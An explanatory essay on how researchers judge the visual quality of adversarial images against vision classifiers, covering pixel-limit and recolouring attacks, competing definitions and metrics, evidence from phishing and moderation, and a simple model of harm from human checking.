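# Judging the visual quality of adversarial images when no agreed metric exists

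## Adversarial images and what "visual quality" can mean

An adversarial image is an image made to cause a vision model to err. The model is usually a classifier, which gives a picture a label such as "bicycle" or "green lizard". Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the victim model errs. This rate is easy to compute, but it is much harder to establish whether the attacked images still look right to a person, and researchers have no agreed measure for that.

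Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this deliberately broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it depends on an attacker having supplied the image, not on how the image was made. Much of the literature has used a narrower definition, in which a photograph that the model labels correctly is changed slightly so that the model labels it wrongly.

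### A small change to every pixel

The classic attack of this narrower kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel in a colour picture. An attacker who has access to the model works out, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong. The attacker then moves every number by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

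altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and J the cost function, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. In the best-known demonstration, ε was .007, corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The change was invisible, but GoogLeNet's label for the image changed.

Such tiny steps work because they add up. A simple linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an ε of .007 raises the sum by about a thousand times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be fooled in the same way.

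The cap on ε limits an Lp norm, one of a family of formulas for the size of the pixel difference between two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L0 norm is the number of changed pixels. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that earlier studies could take the correct label as known, because a tight limit kept the altered image close to one that already had a label. That closeness also let researchers assume the image still looked good without inspecting it.

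How well the limit does this job depends on its size. Attacks that researchers build on one model and then try on others commonly allow 16/255, or sixteen of those smallest steps. At that setting, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found visible colour speckle and ringing along edges, because strong attacks push many pixels to the limit. People do not always notice the changes, however. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which viewers sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 steps and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Those figures are hard to interpret without the rate at which the same viewers flagged clean images, which rose at the smaller limit, as one would expect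 if they were guessing. In a second test, where all the images obeyed the 16-step limit, viewers had to pick the 20 most perturbed images out of 40. They picked 84% of those from one attack and only about 30% of those from two others.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), a team member manually edited images of handwritten digits, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, so that both people and the model would misread them. Viewers gave the original label 3% of the time, compared with 95% for unedited digits. When an ordinary attack changed 4.9% of the pixels, viewers still gave the original label 97% of the time. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that a lower limit might have prevented people's errors. A pixel limit therefore works as a check on appearance when it is very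 small, but becomes less reliable as it rises.

### Recolouring, and the loss of the limit

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) dropped the limit. It built on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. The attack converts a picture into hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (vividness) and value (brightness). It leaves brightness alone, since that carries the object's structure, and shifts hue and saturation each by a uniform amount across the image. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts, stopping when the victim model misclassifies the image. The hue shift can land anywhere on the wheel, but the range for saturation starts at zero and widens with each try, because very low or very high saturation makes a picture grey or garish.

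On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of the VGG16 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, a single random change of hue was enough to cause a misclassification. The accuracy of a second network, trained specifically to resist small pixel changes, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

These changes are enormous in pixel terms. Hosseini and Poovendran reported that the object stayed recognisable in every adversarial image, which seems plausible because the brightness channel is untouched. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a believable picture, since a green horse satisfies the constraint as well as a brown one. No one checked the images with viewers either, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people see such images, lists Hosseini and Poovendran's paper among those that neglect image quality evaluation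 altogether.

An unrestricted attack has no fixed limit on pixel change. It is also a semantic attack if it changes meaningful features such as colour, texture or objects while the correct label stays the same. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which presents a recolouring method, describes one attack that makes a traffic sign look rusted, another that blends in texture from a different picture, and several that recolour images by more careful rules than a uniform shift. Newer attacks use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the picture. Without a pixel limit, none of these attacks automatically ensures that the correct label stays the same. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, so human judges had to decide the true class of every image.

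### Four properties under one word

Contest judges of that kind only decide what the picture shows. Researchers who study unrestricted attacks usually want to assess more than that, and they use "quality", "naturalness" and "imperceptibility" as if they meant the same thing. These words cover at least four properties, and an image can have any one of them while lacking another.

Label preservation means that people still give the altered image its original label. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish stricter versions, where a picture of a particular person may have to remain a picture of that person, from looser ones, where any cat may replace the original cat. A CIFAR10 photograph with its saturation raised to the maximum keeps its label because the object is still easy to recognize, though the image would hardly look like an ordinary snapshot.

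Indistinguishability means that people cannot tell the altered image from its original. It is a matter of degree, since it depends on how long viewers look and how hard they try to find a difference. It also doesn't depend on whether the picture is good. If each pixel of a blurred, badly lit photograph changes by one step, the result is an equally poor photograph that nobody can tell from the original.

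An adversarial image is non-suspicious if a person who sees only that image takes it for an ordinary one. *Scale-free and Task-agnostic Attack* (2022) describes its patterns as "noticeable but natural to human eyes" and hard to identify as an attack without the original. If that is right, such images are non-suspicious but not indistinguishable from the originals, because a viewer comparing the two would notice the patterns. Sharif's retouched digits are probably non-suspicious too, even though they lost their original labels. Viewers who misread them were nearly as confident, at 4.19 on a five-point scale, as viewers of untouched digits, at 4.47.

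That leaves technical quality, meaning sharpness, noise and artefacts. One of the sample images in *SCOOTER* is a photograph of a green lizard that Natural Color Fool has given a prominent, unrealistic red colouring. Recolouring does not blur a picture, so the lizard can be sharp and still look obviously wrong. Because the image's class is "green lizard", it is also unclear whether the recolouring preserves the label. The speckled images at 16/255 are technically flawed, but people can still name the object.

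Measurements become unreliable when one scale combines separate properties, such as how good an image looks and how visible its distortion is. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers saw each adversarial image next to its original for two seconds and scored it from 1 to 5, where the top score meant "excellent visual quality with almost imperceptible distortion". A crisp, attractive picture with an obviously different colour scheme has no clear place on that scale, because its quality is excellent but its distortion is highly perceptible. Two careful raters could reasonably disagree by several points. *AdvSPADE* (2019), which presents an attack on models that label every pixel of a scene, assessed realism and meaning separately. It used a computed score for realism and asked crowd workers, three per question, whether the image had kept its meaning.

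### A formal definition

Fazlija and colleagues found discussions of unrestricted attacks imprecise in just this way, and wrote a definition that researchers can test. It starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the victim model gets right. The attacker applies some transformation that no Lp limit on pixels governs, and obtains x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if three conditions hold:

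1. The label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. The victim model gives x′ some other label.
3. The average human rating of x′ for signs of modification differs from the average for x by no more than a tolerance, Δ.

Without the opening assumptions, an attacker could succeed by submitting an unaltered photograph that the model already misclassified, or by changing the model's prediction from one valid label to another for the same picture.

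The ratings run from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and the tolerance in the study was 0.2. Raters see one image at a time and may never see the original of an altered picture. The paper's third condition, despite its name "Δ-imperceptibility", therefore measures something much closer to non-suspiciousness than to indistinguishability. Technical flaws affect the ratings only to the extent that raters take them for signs of tampering. The condition also applies to average ratings. If real photographs average +1, an attack could lower the ratings of one image in fifteen to −2, leave the rest unchanged, and still meet the tolerance.

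Altered images are compared with their source images, rather than with an ideal photograph, so that they are not marked down for faults the attacker did not introduce. ImageNet, the collection behind much of this research, consists of older pictures with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts that a present-day viewer may find odd. In the study's ratings, even unaltered photographs averaged about +0.6 to +1.0, well short of +2. Comparison with the source also works for cartoons, synthetic scenes and virtual-reality objects, which no one would mistake for photographs.

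This definition excludes some attacks. Song and colleagues trained a generator to produce images of a chosen class, then searched its outputs for pictures that the victim model misclassified. These pictures have no original, so an evaluator cannot compare their labels or ratings with those of an original. Song and colleagues therefore used a much wider definition, which counts any image that the model labels differently from people, and had five crowd workers vote on each picture. Their example was a newly manufactured stop sign, perhaps with a different font or a smaller size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated adversarial images from a written instruction and called the evaluation of such images "still a blank in practice". They made the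 generator also produce a harmless twin of each adversarial image to stand in for the missing original.

### Three kinds of metric

Hu and colleagues wanted a matching image for each adversarial one because many metrics need two images. Full-reference metrics compare an altered image with its original. Some measure pixel error, and others, of which SSIM is the best known, compare local structure. Newer ones, including LPIPS and TOPIQ, compare the features a neural network extracts from both images. No-reference metrics use one image alone. NIQE, for example, measures how far an image departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs. Distribution metrics compare a set of altered images with a set of real ones, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the common choice.

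Each kind of score relates most closely to a different property. Full-reference scores relate to indistinguishability, no-reference scores mostly to technical quality, and FID to the realism of a collection of images, not of any single image. None of them checks the label. They can also measure something unintended. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses full-reference scores to compare several attacks, and notes that one of them, NatADiff, synthesises its images from a class label. For NatADiff, the scores therefore compare two unrelated pictures of the same kind of object.

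The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a viewer. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that removing a few important edges can transform what people see while changing the pixels very little. Semantic attacks make this problem worse because their effect depends on which object has changed. A background wall looks natural in almost any colour, but a face or a sky does not, so viewers may not notice a large repainted wall, while a small patch of green skin would ruin the picture.

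More refined scores have the same problem. Sharif and colleagues took a portrait of the actress Judi Dench and swapped in the face of the actor Daniel Craig. The two pictures had an SSIM of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The original portrait and a copy with random noise added scored only 0.87, although both showed the same person.

Dai and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no universally perfect metric for imperceptibility exists, and reported nine scores from all three families. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) judges its edited images with a multimodal language model as verifier, a feature-similarity score, FID and five no-reference metrics. Using several scores does not establish which images look better when the scores disagree. The rival attacks in that paper's comparison include ACA and DiffAttack, which both redraw images with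 diffusion models. Two of the five no-reference metrics, both trained on ratings of how attractive photographs are, score ACA higher, while the other three score DiffAttack higher.

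## The view that an attack need not look good to do harm

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most attackers don't need a good-looking picture, which would make disagreement between scores matter less. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defending models. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small Lp limit. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, and some implied that the attacks were dangerous partly because the changes were hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to obey these rules.

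Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, had intended the rules about small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solutions might also work on harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions to the toy problem did not seem to work on harder ones.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker must alter a picture that someone else chose so that nobody can see the change. This *indistinguishable* case is the closest to the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack under this restriction, and found no compelling example.

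A *content-preserving* attacker also starts from a given picture but can change it in any way that leaves its content intact. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. The viewers are willing participants, so they will put up with strange cropping or a large border as long as they can enjoy the fight. Real pirates do make such large, obvious changes. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person must also keep the victim recognisable, but the people who see those pictures are bystanders rather than willing participants.

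*Content-constrained* attackers don't need a starting picture. Spammers build their image advertisements from scratch, and the image only has to deliver the advertisement and get past the filter. A troll who will settle for getting any objectionable image onto a social network has similar freedom.

A *non-suspicious* attacker may submit anything that a person would take for real. Suppose a site has banned a group of people, and its cameras compare every visitor with a database of their faces. Guards who don't know the banned faces check that visitors have their faces uncovered and watch for odd behaviour. The attacker can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, even if it doesn't resemble their own. Without the guards, the disguise doesn't have to look real either, and the attacker is *unconstrained*. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition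 is also unconstrained, because nobody else is there to object to what the thief shows the camera.

These attackers need little visual quality. The pirate and the harasser need the content to survive, which is a form of label preservation. The disguised visitor needs to be non-suspicious. Only the first attacker needs a result that people cannot tell from an original, and none of them needs sharpness or clean edges beyond what the content requires. The argument therefore weakens the case for visual quality as a general criterion, but appearance may still matter wherever someone is looking. Gilmer and colleagues also described their scenarios as sketches and did not claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems they mentioned. In 2018, the five researchers looked for a case that requires indistinguishability and found none, but a single good example could overturn that result.

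### Easier ways to fool a machine

In the papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the most common motivating example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it. They objected that an attacker who wants cars to crash has no reason to be subtle. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and the sign may fail against the model the car uses, or when the light or viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to design for missing stop signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

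In two of their other examples, the attacker would want to fool people as well as the machine. One earlier proposal was a licence plate that traffic cameras misread but that still looks right to a police officer. However, people can review the camera's photographs, and a driver who wrongly receives a ticket can contest it, so a misreading would only guarantee that a person looks at the plate. The attacker would do better with a plate that human reviewers can't read either. Similarly, if a machine reads a cheque as a larger sum, the payment is likely to be reversed quickly once a bank teller compares the image with the transaction, whereas a traditional forgery would fool the teller too. Nearly every evaluation of adversarial images requires label preservation, which would be a handicap in both of these cases.

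An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. If a model makes some mistakes on ordinary pictures, someone who keeps submitting such pictures will eventually find one it gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the "test set attack". They illustrated it with *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had posted pictures that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

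They also ran a small experiment on what was then the best defence against small changes to handwritten digits. They altered only the background pixels, without trying to be subtle, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew a line at a random angle across each digit. Half the time they needed six tries or fewer to find a line that caused an error, and they used no knowledge of the model's internals. People can easily see the lines and still read the digits. A researcher who discarded such images for looking bad would have concluded that the defence was sound.

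*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* adds that an attacker can often find a moment when nobody is watching. Researchers usually require the change to be invisible because someone would otherwise notice and report it, but a system that verifies millions of faces is there so that people don't have to look at them. The argument is persuasive for fully automated checks, but less so for a road sign, which hundreds of drivers may pass in a day.

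### A contest with no rule about quality

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed turned this view into rules. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggested that attackers take new photographs, edit several into one, render a scene in 3D software or use an image generator. They explained that they gave attackers this freedom because real attackers often face no "small modification" constraint.

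Defenders would submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would get full access to the code and the trained model. A single confident mistake would break a defence. A model could abstain on any number of attack images, but to qualify it would have to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, so it could not abstain on everything. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

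At least three human labellers would judge whether each attack image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, choosing from four answers ranging from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Labellers were to give a definite answer only if they were confident that no colleague would guess the opposite. An image counted only if every labeller answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden, and it had to be real rather than a toy or a drawing, although a photorealistic rendering was acceptable.

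The organisers would discard ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and unclear ones, such as an aerial view of a park. They wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so that a failure would be hard to excuse. A defender who still thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which would either ask more labellers or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, since they could upload a similar picture instead and each team had up to ten attempts a day. Before paying the main prize, the board would review every image the labellers had rejected.

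These rules allow a garish, speckled bicycle as an attack but exclude a beautiful photograph of a bicycle half hidden by a hedge. Their only requirement for realism is the ban on drawings. Requiring a unanimous label is workable because birds and bicycles are so different, but it would be much harder with the reddened green lizard in *SCOOTER*, whose label is open to dispute.

The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up, in which defenders faced 2,100 images from three fixed attacks. Two of these made limited pixel changes and the third rotated and shifted the picture. An ordinary network correctly classified only 1.6% of the images from one of the pixel attacks. The leaderboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* shows a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on all three attacks, with the model free to abstain on a fifth of the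 images. The organisers wrote in a status note that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the note on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates it to April 2020. The last change to the code came in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a repository record updated in December 2025. The labellers had sorted ordinary photographs to build the dataset, but there is no sign that they ever judged pictures from attackers competing for a prize, so it is unknown how often they would have disagreed.

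### What real attackers do

If appearance matters as little as this view holds, real attackers should be getting crude pictures past automated systems. The best-known evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), whose title refers to the calculations behind attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The researchers, some of them from security and technology companies, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in this technical sense.

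Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a trusted brand's website to steal passwords or money. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple visual tricks that people have known about for decades.

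Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. However, the third-placed team was the first of the leading teams to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. The researchers concluded that counting attempts, as is usual in research, leaves out the time an attacker spends. An attacker who wants to save time has little reason to improve the look of an image that already works.

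The researchers acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so it would miss the most successful invisible ones. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it consists of pages that the detector could not classify confidently. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind, which sends doubtful pages to human analysts but treats a page as benign if it bears little resemblance to any known brand. A page that fooled the detector completely would never reach the analysts. The data therefore show that crude methods are common, but they are much weaker evidence of how rare refined ones are.

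Later papers have mostly repeated the finding without extending it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, cites it as a reason to doubt that such attacks are practical in that field. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) instead reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Recurring problems included attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and demonstrations by academics that criminals would have no obvious reason to repeat.

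Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of screenshots of phishing pages that the commercial detector had failed to block. Most were "poorly crafted", and the researchers thought most people would probably have suspected something. They then showed both crude and careful pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. People easily spotted the crude pages, but some of the careful ones deceived almost everyone, including participants with IT expertise.

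Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran a larger comparison with 470 people. Half of them judged ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones. The other half judged pages that had got past a detector, some made by the researchers and some by real criminals. The criminals' pages were easier to recognise as phishing than ordinary phishing pages. Of the researchers' four kinds of alteration, only added typing errors made a page clearly more noticeable. Participants tended to overlook much larger visual changes, such as a new background image. They knew the study was about phishing, so people going about their day would probably notice less.

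Both studies support the claim that ugly attacks get through filters. They fit less well with the idea that ugliness has no downside for the attacker. As Yuan and colleagues stressed, getting past the detector is necessary but not sufficient, because a phishing page must then deceive a person. A phisher who reaches enough people can presumably still profit from a page that most of them recognise as fake, but neither study measured how much money or data the pages collected.

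More recent cases follow the same pattern as image spam. *Best of the Worst*, a round-up published by the email-security company IRONSCALES in April 2026, includes a scam document whose harmful content was all inside an image, with no text links for a scanner to extract. In a separate account, IRONSCALES described a fake shop receipt that arrived as a single picture in an almost empty email. The recipients had to see these pictures for the scams to work, so the senders did not try to hide them. Both accounts come from a company that sells protection against such messages. The filters were looking for suspicious text, links and code, so these cases are evidence that visible images can get past automated checks, but not that they can make a vision model misread them.

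### Deniability and duration

Gilmer and colleagues raised the main objection to their own position. In many of their scenarios, the attacker would benefit from a less visible change, such as through better deniability or more time before detection. They replied that the attacker does not need these advantages. An attacker who cannot produce an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different picture.

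That reply is good advice for defenders, who should not ignore visible attacks. It is a weaker reason to ignore appearance when comparing two attacks that fool the model equally often. A fallen stop sign is obvious to passers-by, and someone will soon put it back up. A sign that only cars misread could stay in place for months, and total harm depends on how long an attack lasts as well as how often it works.

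Some attackers need an image to go unnoticed for longer than others do. A phone thief needs to succeed only once, and a spammer whose image stops working can make another. A harasser has more to lose, because a social network may let users report pictures and may ban an uploader after the first offence. Someone who wants cars to fail at a particular junction needs the altered sign to survive every inspection until the cars arrive.

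An attack can also be deniable without being subtle. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone attacking a stop sign could use stickers, scratches or any other defacement. Passers-by would see the damage at once but could easily take it for ordinary vandalism. They raised a similar doubt about attacks on voice assistants. One such attack plays a brief, unintelligible noise, and another hides the command in a recording that is 99% similar to a clean one. They wrote that whether the second would arouse much less suspicion depends on where the device is used.

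## The view that visual quality is part of the threat

Arousing suspicion hinders an attacker only if the suspicious person can act on it. The argument for treating visual quality as part of the threat is that such a person is often present. A guard can turn a visitor away, and a radiologist can refuse to trust a scan. An attack that fools the model 90% of the time may still achieve very little if the image also has to get past a person.

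In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to attacks on real objects, such as patterns on a car that confuse a detection model. People can often spot these patterns easily and remove them. Many attack designers seem to agree that this is a problem. Of the 48 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 20 stressed that their attack looked natural or stealthy, although 11 of those included no experiment to support the claim.

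### Who looks, and what they can compare

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that visual quality is part of the threat at one kind of checkpoint, where face-recognition software admits only people on a list and a guard stands nearby. An earlier attack used specially made glasses to fool the software, but Gilmer and colleagues thought an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which would also fool the guard. The guard probably looks for only a few seconds and has never seen the attacker's own face, but may be able to compare the visitor with the photograph the software has matched. If the guard makes that comparison, the disguise has to be non-suspicious and resemble the person in the photograph. If the guard doesn't check the photograph, any believable face will do.

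On the road, other drivers see an altered car or sign briefly and have no unaltered version to compare it with. The attack therefore only has to be non-suspicious, and that standard may be quite low. Li and colleagues showed viewers simulated cars for 2.5 seconds each. The viewers rated the best of five attacks at 2.77 out of 5, well below plain cars at 3.93 but close to cars with harmless decorative paintwork at 2.85, so drivers may mistake an attack for unusual paintwork. The researchers chose the viewing time to suit their eye tracker and avoid tiring people, so it doesn't reproduce a driver's divided attention. Changing the lighting, angle or distance could raise ratings by up to 35%, so the chance of noticing an attack also depends on viewing conditions.

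A content moderator has a little longer. University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study of moderators in India, who routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each. They would not normally have an original to compare. How much the look of the image matters depends on whether the harm is visible in it. If someone alters a violent photograph so that a filter passes it, a moderator who opens it will still see the violence, however subtle the alteration. But if a seller alters a photograph of a kettle so that a shop's software lists it as a medical device, the picture contains nothing objectionable, and coloured speckle may be the only sign of the attack.

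Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, made a similar point about hospitals. If invisible noise makes diagnostic software report cancer on a scan that shows none, a radiologist who reads the scan may easily see that the answer doesn't fit, so an attack can fail even when the altered image is indistinguishable from the original. They tested a harder case, in which an image generator inserted cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms or removed it from cancerous ones. Of the 363 mammograms that the software had classified correctly before alteration, it misclassified 69.1% afterwards. These images change what the scan appears to show, so they don't preserve the label, but they still have to pass for real anatomy.

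Five breast radiologists then looked at a mix of altered and genuine mammograms, one at a time and without the originals. They took as long as they thought reasonable, roughly 7 to 19 seconds per image. Each caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the two slowest readers had the lowest overall accuracy. In a real hospital, the patient's earlier scans and notes could also reveal that someone had substituted a completely different image.

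In some attacks, such as phishing, the viewer is also the person the attacker must deceive. The victim rarely has the genuine page to compare, and knowing it well may not help. Yuan and colleagues found that participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it, probably because they were overconfident.

A picture that has to spread also depends on its audience. People scrolling through a feed usually won't know the original, but they may not share a blotchy or blurred picture, so technical quality matters even without a comparison. Someone who alters their own family photographs to defeat face recognition has the originals and plenty of time to compare. That person may abandon a tool that leaves any visible pattern, so the altered photographs need to be almost indistinguishable from the originals. How much visible damage ordinary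 users would tolerate is a guess.

### A simple model of harm

These settings differ mainly in how often a person looks and how likely that person is to notice something. A simple formula combines both with attack success:

expected harm = s × (1 − r × d) × v

Here s is the attack success rate, r is the share of images that a person checks, d is the chance that the checker notices the attack, and v is the damage done by one image that fools the model and escapes notice. The formula assumes that an image does no harm once somebody notices the attack. It also assumes that people are as likely to notice the attack in images that fool the model as in those that don't.

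Consider two invented attacks with the same v. Attack A is strong but crude, with s = 0.92 and d = 0.9. Attack B looks much better but works less often, with s = 0.43 and d = 0.3. If nobody checks, A does more than twice as much harm, 0.92 against 0.43 in units of v. If somebody checks every image, A's harm drops to 0.92 × 0.1, or about 0.09, while B's drops only to 0.43 × 0.7, or about 0.30. The two attacks are equally harmful when

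r = (0.92 − 0.43) / (0.92 × 0.9 − 0.43 × 0.3) ≈ 0.70

Ranking these attacks by success alone correctly identifies the more harmful one until people check about 70% of images. That is a high threshold for anyone who thinks appearance matters, and it results from the large gap between the attacks' success rates. If A succeeded only half the time, B would become the more harmful attack once people checked about 22% of images.

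Both sides of the dispute can find convincing examples because they choose settings with different values of r, such as a stolen phone, where nobody checks what the thief holds up to it, and a phishing page, which every victim looks at.

The formula leaves out some things that could change the ranking, such as the fact that attackers can often try again. Suppose an attacker needs only one success, has ten independent tries and loses nothing when caught. With no checking, both attacks are almost certain to work, so A's higher success rate gives it very little advantage. With full checking, the attacker has a 62% chance of getting through with A and a 97% chance with B.

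Getting caught usually sets an attacker back, because a single alarm may lead a platform to ban the account or repair the model. If an attacker sends images one at a time until somebody catches one, the expected number of successful images before then is s × (1 − rd) / rd. With 10% of images checked, this is about 9 for A and 14 for B, and B stays ahead at any checking rate above zero. An attacker who plans to send only a few images would still do better with A when checks are rare. For long campaigns, though, B's advantage is probably the best argument that appearance matters even when people check few images.

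The argument is weaker if checkers notice an attack but don't act on it. If they act on only half of the attacks they notice, A remains the more harmful attack even when people look at every image. This is a realistic worry, because the moderators in the University of Queensland account tended to pick the items they could settle fastest and leave complicated ones waiting.

### Attack success and distortion in medical images

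Evaluators would not need to measure s and d separately if one reliably predicted the other. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, examined a closely related question using tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They ran seven attacks at five pixel limits, from 2/255 to 32/255. Using seven models, they built the altered images on one model and tested them on that model and others of the same broad type. For each of the 3,500 resulting combinations, they recorded the attack success rate and three measures of distortion: SSIM, the L2 norm and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), another measure of pixel error.

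Attack success had almost no linear relation to SSIM, PSNR or L2. The correlations were −0.11, −0.04 and 0.03 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Raising the pixel limit sixteenfold increased average success only from 75.5% to 79.0% when the researchers attacked one convolutional network, a long-established type of vision model, with images built on another.

If real systems behaved like this, appearance would matter a great deal, because an attacker could switch to the faintest changes and lose only 3.5 percentage points in success rate. If people noticed half of the heavily altered images they checked and none of the faintly altered ones, the faint attack would do more harm once they checked about 9% of all images.

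There are good reasons to doubt that real systems would behave like this. Curl and colleagues used models trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the medical images, and counted every altered image that a model mislabelled as a success. A model that has never learned to distinguish skin lesions will mislabel many of them without any attack, so part of the reported success is probably ordinary error, which would stay much the same whatever the pixel limit. Many success rates were also close to 100%, so they had little room to rise with distortion.

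The three distortion measures were nearly interchangeable too. PSNR and L2 ranked the combinations in exactly opposite orders, as expected, since both are calculated from the same pixel differences, and SSIM almost matched them. The study did not use human viewers or test attacks that recolour or redraw a picture. Its recommendation to report distortion alongside attack success is sensible, but the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about working diagnostic systems.

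### How often people check, and what they notice

There is little field evidence on how often people check the images that models receive. Most of it comes from social media, where EU law requires platforms to report their moderation decisions. According to the trade news site Social Media Today, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review.

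Platforms seem to vary widely in how much they automate moderation, although the records are unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million decisions that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok's were mostly fully automated. X declared nearly all of its decisions to be manual but made them almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a person looking at each post. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports, but marked no decisions in the public database as fully automated.

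Even if accurate, such figures cover posts that a platform acted against, not the adversarial images that its filter missed. In a report on content moderation, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explained that posts typically become visible within seconds and that human moderators review those that a classifier has flagged or someone has reported. An image that fools the classifier will therefore reach a moderator only if someone reports it. That could make r far lower for successful attacks than for uploads in general, which favours the view that appearance matters little. But the users who might report an image can see it, and they may be more likely to report one that looks strange.

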